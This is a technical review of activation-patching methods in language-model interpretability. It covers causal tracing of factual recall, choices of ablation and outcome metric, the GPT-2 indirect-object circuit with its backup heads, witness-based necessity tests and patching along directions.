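P and P* are the probabilities before and after patching. If r and r′ are the same answer, the two terms nearly cancel, and a 10% rise in that answer's probability scores 0.005. If the answers differ, a change of similar size in each scores 0.1. If Stolfo and colleagues used the formula unchanged, the layers where the effects peaked are better evidence. The MLP effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for different answers but at layers 14 to 18 for the same answer, while the attention effect peaked at layer 13 in both cases.

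A further experiment links the late MLP effect to arithmetic ability. Stolfo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pythia, on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The effect in its middle-to-late MLP layers at the end of the prompt appeared only after this training. Locating the effect does not explain how those layers calculate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models' method as a "bag of heuristics".

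## Factual recall: what to put in place of an activation

Stolfo and colleagues patched layers to find where a language model computes a sum. A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues had used patching to find where a model recalls a fact, a procedure they called *causal tracing* (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Later researchers repeated the experiment with other replacement values and outcome measures, and some of them located recall in different parts of the same network.

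### Three runs of one fact

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that knows the fact continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers store all of its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
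3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one internal state to its clean value. Everything after that state is computed as usual.

This is denoising. If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, the effects are:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues average the total effect and the indirect effect over many facts and abbreviate the results as ATE and AIE. Their ATE is the average *total* effect, not the average treatment effect. It measures how much damage the noise does, so it is one number for the whole experiment and doesn't describe any particular component. Their AIE, the average indirect effect, is the average treatment effect of restoring a state, with corrupted prompts as the reference distribution. Later work on editing models, such as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*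 (2023), uses the same abbreviations.

### Where the effects appeared

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that it recalled correctly. Noise lowered the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and Meng and colleagues report an ATE of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this loss different restorations recovered.

| Restored activations | Position | AIE (points) |
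|---|---|---|
| State after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

Restoring the very last state must bring back the whole clean output, so large effects at the end of the prompt are expected. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject. A state there contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so its effect doesn't come from layer 15 alone. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the other rows cover ten layers at once.

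Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers by restoring a state while keeping the later MLP outputs at that position fixed to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

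The averages combine facts that differ in which token and layer matter most. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". Choosing the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact raised the mean probability to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points instead of 8.7.

### One component, seven scores

Noise is only one of several values that can replace an activation. Suppose a component A equals 1 for half of a model's inputs and 3 for the other half, and the model outputs A², which is 1 or 9. An analyst overwrites A and measures the mean squared change in the output:

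| Replacement for A | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| A plus noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 5.2 |
| The best constant, √5 | 16 |
| Its mean, 2 | 17 |
| Its value on a random input | 32 |
| Zero | 41 |
| Its value on an input of the other kind | 64 |
| A plus noise, standard deviation 2 | 128 |

The model and the component are the same in every row.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for the best constant. Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component with the fixed value a* that changes the model's outputs least on average:

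a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(output with A = a, original output)]

They distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes what the component conveyed about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never arose in training. A constant conveys nothing about the input, so every constant deletes the same information, and any difference in damage between constants must come from spoofing. A random replacement chosen independently of the input is a mixture of constants, so it can't do better than the best constant. In the example, deletion accounts for at most 16 of zero ablation's score of 41, so at least 25 comes from spoofing. Adding noise can score below 16 because it leaves part of the original value in place.

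The difference is large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time on sentences that the model must complete with one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one based on activations from prompts with other names, a method that keeps most of the prompt intact. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

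Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to measure how much information a component supplies, but a poor way to find out whether the network depends on that component at all. If A were always 3, its best replacement would be 3 and its score would be zero, even though setting A to zero would change every output from 9 to 0.

### Noise or another subject

The choice of replacement also matters for the subject of the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL using a second real subject instead of noise. They used 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower (Paris) and one about the Kinkakuji Temple (Kyoto), and restored five MLP layers at a time.

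With noise, the effects at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With a swapped subject, this peak was barely noticeable. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network as well as removing the subject, because it creates inputs unlike any in training. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Certain heads near the output normally give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap they kept this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they divided their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide this attention brought back the full preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

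The two methods also measure different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country somebody leads. The swap finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that represent that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Noise can disrupt these components as well, so a higher peak with noise isn't necessarily an artefact. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is, though they recommend swapping where a suitable pair exists. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, they found that swaps gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did.

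The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that the total effect almost disappeared when they reduced the noise to one standard deviation, which left little for any restoration to recover. Noise from another distribution, such as a uniform one, gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. They describe their results as robust to the form of the corruption, which seems true for different kinds of noise but not for swapped subjects.

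Li and Janson tried a third option, replacing the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant. They measure the AIE as a share of the lost probability, so their figures can't be compared with the percentage points above. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the loss, while the highest value with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% for noise.

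The high peak is partly a product of the method, because they trained each component's constant to make restoring that component work as well as possible. The low values are more convincing. If layers 15 to 23 recover almost nothing even with a constant chosen to favour them, they probably contribute little at that position. Results from both methods also support Meng and colleagues' finding that the attention layers around layer 32 are important there.

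### Probability or logits

The choice of outcome can change which subject tokens seem most important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the total for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last subject token matters more.

| Corruption | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
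| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. With noise, the last subject token has the largest effect on probability but a smaller effect than the middle tokens on the logit difference.

For example, suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.05. Restoring one layer at the last token adds 4 to the difference and raises the probability to 0.73, a gain of 0.68. Restoring any one of four layers at a middle token adds 1.25 and raises the probability to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. The middle token's four effects add up to 5 in logits, more than the last token's 4, but to only 0.40 in probability, less than the last token's 0.68. When the starting probability is low, measuring effects in probability gives more weight to one large contribution than to several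 small ones.

The same curve inflates the effect of restoring several layers together. Restoring all four middle-token layers in the example adds 5 to the logit difference and 0.83 to the probability, and this gain in probability is twice the sum of the gains from restoring each layer separately. Using noise and probability as in the original study, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring a window of layers in GPT-2 XL was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak from summing single-layer effects. Windows usually gave higher peaks with other outcome measures too, so the curve is probably not the whole explanation. Restoring a window also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. The 6.6-point effect for the MLP layers is therefore a joint effect of ten layers, and no single layer need have a strong effect.

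Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that suppress the correct answer. In the name-completion task, a swap left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022, which the test missed because it was within two standard deviations of the average head. Measuring by logit difference, which has no lower bound, detected the head.

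Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it is unaffected by any component that raises both answers' logits equally. They also examined the score that Stolfo and colleagues used for arithmetic, which divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its value before patching. This value is usually tiny after a swap, so dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers and makes the peak look sharper.

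### Editing a fact somewhere else

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. If the fact is stored in that layer, an edit there should work especially well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact they measured two things at nine layers:

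- the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that comes back when they restore five MLP layers around that layer, at whichever token gives the largest effect
- the rewrite score, which is how far an edit at that layer raises the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise

If tracing located the best place to edit, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

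These percentages overstate the case. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the variance attributed to the layer must come from edits failing at layer 28. Results that aren't close to the maximum score are better evidence. On reworded prompts, where edits often fail to carry over, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

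Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer when the subject is noised. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the layer and tracing results together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite scores than the layer alone, with the largest gain in the noised-subject task. They reached the same conclusion when they measured importance by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

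Hase and colleagues offer their own reply to the puzzle, which is that tracing and editing answer different questions. In the vocabulary of this report, they have different estimands:

| | Causal tracing | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | One activation, set to its clean value | The weights of a layer, set to new values |
| Prompt | Noised subject | Original subject |
| Outcome | Probability of the true answer | Probability of a false answer |

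Changing the weights also affects every later prompt, while restoring an activation affects only one run. Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 1 to the logit for "Seattle". Tracing would pick out the second layer, but an editor could lower the logit by 6 in any of the three, provided the later layers pass the change along. As Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

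On this reply, causal tracing still measures where information flows in a particular run, but it loses some of the support that ROME seemed to give it. A successful edit at a middle layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there if an edit at almost any other layer would have worked as well. Tracing did help direct ROME to the last subject token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

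### Other models

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In all four, MLP layers had large effects at the last subject token, though the layer where the effect peaked varied by model. Early attention layers mattered more at that token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced SpiritLM, which reads and produces both text and speech. Its developers started from Llama 2, a text model, and trained it on a mixture of the two. Modica and colleagues used the facts from the 2022 study and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud for the spoken prompts. With written prompts, the traces were nearly identical to those of the original text model, with strong effects at the subject and at the end of the prompt. With spoken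 prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject.

The written result extends the pattern to another family of models, but it uses the same kind of noise, so it doesn't address Zhang and Nanda's objections. The spoken result is harder to interpret. A spoken name takes up many short sound tokens, and restoring one of them may recover less of the name than restoring a text token does. The AIE also isn't divided by the total effect, so it would shrink if the model gave its answers to speech a lower probability to begin with. Some recordings may also have been unclear, since a speech recogniser got 19% of the words wrong. Modica and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the weaker traces come from how the model handles facts or from noise and the matching of sounds to words.

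The evidence for larger models comes from a different experiment. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models on puzzles that need two facts. For example, given a series of cities each followed by a capital, the model has to identify the last city's country and then name that country's capital. The researchers replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of noise, and measured effects with logit differences instead of probabilities.

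In the 27-billion-parameter version, one pair of attention heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. When the researchers copied its activation from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into a prompt about cities and capitals, the capital of the first prompt's country became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time. That capital had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before. The heads therefore seem to carry the country itself, separately from the kind of answer needed. This supports the idea that attention brings facts about a subject to the end of the prompt, but it doesn't test whether MLP layers recall those facts at the subject's last token. The mechanism was weaker and noisier in the 2-billion-parameter version.

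## Backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit

The factual-recall experiments measured how much one state, or one window of layers, contributes to an answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour by finding its *circuit*, the subset of a network's components that carries it out. The network still gave the answer after they removed the three attention heads that seemed to produce it.

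### Which heads produce "Mary"

GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, is given prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The outcome is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, the mean outcome was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

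To trace the answer back through the network, Wang and colleagues invented *path patching*, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Do the same with an altered prompt that has three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. The MLP layers recompute. Store the value that arrives at the receiver.
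4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to this stored value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues started there and found three heads that raise the logit difference strongly, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). They then made the inputs of those heads the receiver and worked backwards. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes:

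| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that information to signal a repeated name |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
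| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

Several tests support these roles. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues simulated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

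The S-inhibition heads transmit information about which name repeats and where it first occurs, but mainly the position. Patching in outputs from other prompts to reverse only the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

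### Faithfulness and its limits

A circuit is *faithful* if, with the rest of the model ablated, it performs the task about as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean over altered prompts. This changed the logit difference by 0.46, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They left all the MLP layers intact, however, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

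A faithful circuit can also leave out components the model uses. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to give the right answer, each is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that includes only one misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking that the two still perform similarly.

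The two tests gave different results for a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model kept working where the simpler circuit failed. The 26-head circuit is also incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, when the original logit difference was 3.56.

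### Self-repair

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had become the main contributors. They picked the eight heads outside the existing classes with the largest direct effects, using a threshold of 2%, and called them backup name movers. Only four of them behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and the other two mainly to "John". The negative name movers also lowered the right answer's score less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

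Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They named it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but compensation can arise without it.

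One experiment measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the layer's own output converted into logits. The total effect is the change in logits when that output is replaced with its value from other prompts and all later layers recompute. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more.

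Across the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between the direct effect and the compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

At that layer, however, almost none of the compensation came from other attention heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer stops raising it. For example, if an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and an MLP layer responds by subtracting 7, removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 3. This negative feedback doesn't require a backup head that becomes active only when another head is removed.

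### Two rock-throwers

A toy model shows why removing a component can be misleading. Suppose the output is P + B, where P is the value of a primary head, originally 1, and B is the value of a backup head that computes 1 − P. The original output is 1 + 0 = 1. Setting P to 0 raises B to 1, so the output stays at 1 and P appears to have no effect. If we also hold B at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, so the measured effect of P is 1.

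Philosophers call this problem *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Halpern's definition of an actual cause correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause because it allows some variables to be held at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds two actual causes in this example, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle, and excludes Billy's throw.

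*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research inherited this problem from the theory that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Patching a single component tests for this kind of dependence. If several components would each be enough to produce the output, the test can miss all of them.

David Lewis, who developed the theory, tried to handle such cases by also counting chains of dependence as causation. Mueller shows that this creates another problem. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, one component in a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though the first has no effect on the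 output.

Mueller gives an example in which considering only effects on the final output hid part of a circuit. The circuit, which continues numbered lists in the small language model Pythia 70M, contained a feature for "the next number" with no inputs. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome, it revealed earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences. Tracing every local dependence would make the graph too large to understand, so Mueller recommends including only some of them.

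Holding variables at their original values does not solve every case of redundancy. In the earlier network that outputs the larger of two hidden units, both units equal 1. If we remove one and hold the other at its original value, the output is still 1, and it changes only if we remove both. To handle both backups and duplicates, a method has to hold some components fixed and also test components in groups.

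### Necessity, sufficiency and witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, do both. They start with the two directions of activation patching, applied to a set of heads, M. Noising tests *necessity* by measuring how much of the behaviour disappears without M's original values. Denoising tests *sufficiency* by measuring how much of the behaviour those values restore by themselves. Both measurements are changes in an output, whereas the PN and PS of a credit decision are shares of cases.

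McGrath and colleagues use a version of the toy model in which the noising and denoising tests disagree, because P is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary. Let u be 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. P normally equals u. B is 0 when P equals u, and u otherwise. In the original run, setting P to 0 makes B equal 1, so the output stays at 1 and the noising effect is 0. In the altered run, setting P to 1 leaves B at 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and the denoising effect is 1.

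To block compensation when measuring necessity, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some components downstream of M, called *witnesses*, at their values from the starting prompt. In the toy model, B is the witness. Researchers seldom know which components will compensate, so the method averages the effects over many randomly drawn combinations of M and witnesses. If B is held fixed in half of the draws, P's average noising effect is 0.5.

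*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the source of the idea of averaging over witnesses, proves that under stated conditions an actual cause in Halpern's sense never gets a score of zero. That proof is about whether an event occurs, but changes in a logit difference can be positive or negative, so they can still average to zero.

On the indirect-object task, the backup name movers had a noising effect of 0.74 without witnesses, compared with 0.14 for the primary name movers. With witnesses, the primary name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

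The toy model explains why the primaries' score rises, but not why the backups' score was already so high. An idle backup, like B, has no effect when we remove it alone. These heads had an effect of 0.74, so they were already contributing.

An earlier paper with the same first author supports this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how each head's noising effect changes once the name movers are gone. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, it changed by no more than 0.02, so they work alongside the primaries instead of replacing them. Other heads did compensate:

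| Head | Class | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The largest of these changes is in a negative name mover. This head is downstream of the name movers, so if it was among the witnesses, some of the rise from 0.14 to 1.16 comes from stopping its reversal rather than from blocking backups.

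The ranking without witnesses may not generalize either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the four backup heads most like name movers ranked between 15th and 128th of the 144 heads by noising, all below the primary head 9.9, which ranked 12th. That paper scored heads individually and used altered prompts with three new names, whereas *Slaying the Hydra* replaced only the second "John".

### What the names mean

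Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". These names can confuse readers who know Pearl's definitions. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays at its baseline but the mediator takes the value it would have under treatment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the original prompt as the treatment and the altered prompt as the baseline, so Pearl's natural indirect effect is their *pure* indirect effect, as they say in a footnote. Their natural indirect effect is what the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the "total indirect effect".

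In the gender-bias experiments, Vig and colleagues treated the original prompt as the baseline, so noising did measure Pearl's natural indirect effect. The two studies use the same name for the same patching direction but choose opposite prompts as the treatment.

The meanings of "necessity" and "sufficiency" also vary between papers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) study how models choose between "is" and "are". They call a component necessary if replacing its activation with its mean removes the model's preference for the right verb. They call it sufficient if copying its activation from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject moves the prediction towards the plural verb. The second intervention is noising, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues use to test necessity. Both labels make sense because the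 patch removes an activation that supports "is" and adds one that supports "are".

Yao and colleagues prefer their sufficiency test to faithfulness because measuring faithfulness requires ablating everything outside the circuit, which is hard to define when the circuit is a single component. Using their tests, they found that in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about whether a subject is singular or plural.

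### Learning which heads to remove together

Averaging over random sets takes too many runs in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner to learn which sets are worth testing. Each head starts with an inclusion score of zero. At each step, the method adds random noise to the scores, selects the k heads with the highest totals and patches them simultaneously on a batch of prompt pairs. It then uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that increase the measured effect, usually that of noising.

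The value of k falls during training, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and small sets help to distinguish between the heads within a useful group. The method normalises the gradients recorded during training, limits extreme values, and uses the results to produce the final ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that these adjustments are engineering choices that don't follow from their theory. The first n heads in the ranking form the n-head circuit.

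They evaluated the circuits by three measures:

- *Kill* is the effect of noising the circuit, as a share of the effect of noising all heads.
- *Faithfulness* is the share of that full effect that the model avoids when they noise only the heads outside the circuit.
- *Net* is kill minus the average damage that the same heads' removal does to other tasks.

The table covers five tasks on three models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is an average over circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits, with the worst result among the 15 task-model combinations in brackets. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effect of patching. MAttr is another method that learns its ranking.

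| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.28) |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| EAP | 0.56 (0.31) | 0.53 (0.28) | 0.45 (0.22) |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.29 (−0.10) |
| MAttr | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.36 (−0.03) |

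The tuned version has the best averages, but the researchers chose its settings separately for each task and measure, using the same scores that the table reports. This gives it an advantage over methods without such a choice. The default version, which uses one configuration per model, clearly beats the gradient methods on kill but hardly improves on noising one head at a time. That procedure's failure to account for interactions motivated the work.

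Its clearer advantage over testing every head is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama, which has 1,024 heads, training took about 15 minutes, while testing every head took 97. But on the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower.

MAttr has the best worst-case faithfulness and beats the default version on that measure in eight of the 15 combinations. On a separate public benchmark, JuntaLearner again did better on kill and net, while MAttr's faithfulness rose faster at small circuit sizes. Each method tends to do better on the measure closest to its training, because MAttr patches everything outside a candidate circuit and JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

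The results give little support to using witnesses to find circuits, and none of the three default configurations uses them. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered net, kill and faithfulness on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised net but lowered the other two. This may be partly because, when kill is measured, the rest of the network recomputes after the circuit is removed, so backups can compensate. Holding witnesses fixed during training blocks that compensation, so training optimises a different quantity from kill. Testing heads in sets, however, improved all three measures on every model compared with training on single heads.

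### With or without compensation

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the parts that would compensate if that layer were lost, and suggest that Halpern's framework may help. The answer depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to stop GPT-2 from completing these sentences needs the effect measured with the backup heads free to compensate, because deleting the three name movers would leave 95% of the logit difference. To explain how "Mary" reached the output on this occasion, a researcher needs the effect measured with compensation blocked, just as an explanation of why the bottle broke should mention Suzy's rock.

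The second kind of effect depends on which components the researcher holds fixed. The S-inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by changing what the name movers attend to. If the researcher holds every later head at its original value, the S-inhibition heads lose almost all of their effect, although they are necessary to the circuit. Yao and colleagues use this dependence by changing a neuron twice, once normally and once with a particular head's input from it held fixed, and attributing the difference to the route through that head. An average over witness sets mixes many such routes, so its size depends on how often the method fixes each component. Researchers therefore need to report the distribution of witness sets as much as the reference distribution of prompts.

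Blocking compensation can also exaggerate a component's importance. In the negative-feedback example, holding the MLP layer fixed gives the attention layer an effect of 10, but it leaves the MLP layer subtracting 7 in response to a signal that no longer exists. In normal operation, the subtraction always accompanies the signal, so the attention layer raises the logit by only 3. Blocking compensation is easier to justify for a true backup, because it was idle in the original run.

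*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proposes to measure the disagreement between noising and denoising instead of trying to remove it:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. It is negative for a head with active substitutes and positive for a head that works only in combination with others, such as the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, so denoising ranks eight of the nine outside the top 26, while noising ranks all nine inside it.

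The interaction also shows that the 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised. With altered prompts that had three new names, noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75.

How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between them was 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three new ones. In GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15 with three new names. Small changes to the prompt allow less interaction, which may be why Vig and colleagues, who changed only "she" to "he", found almost none.

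Reporting both effects seems better than choosing between them. For name mover 9.9, the denoising effect is 2.58, the highest of any head, and the noising effect is 0.29. The interaction of −2.28 accounts for the difference. The network performs almost as well without this head, even though the head can supply much of the answer by itself.

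## Patching a direction in activation space

The experiments on backup heads replaced the whole output of an attention head. In GPT-2 Small, that output is a list of 64 numbers, which can carry several pieces of information at once. To learn what a component represents, and not only whether it matters, a researcher has to intervene on only part of that output.

A single neuron is the obvious choice, but one neuron often contributes to several variables, and several neurons often share one variable. Researchers therefore also patch along a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If h is the list of activations and v is a list of weights with length 1, the combination has the value p = v · h. Patching it from a source input into a base input gives:

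patched h = h(base) + [p(source) − p(base)] · v

The part of the activation at right angles to v keeps its base value. If v is nonzero only at one neuron, patching along v is ordinary patching of that neuron. Several directions together span a *subspace*.

### Learning which direction to patch

The tiny network from the first section, which comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows why directions are needed. It outputs a positive number, which counts as "true", only if both of its binary inputs are 1:

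h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

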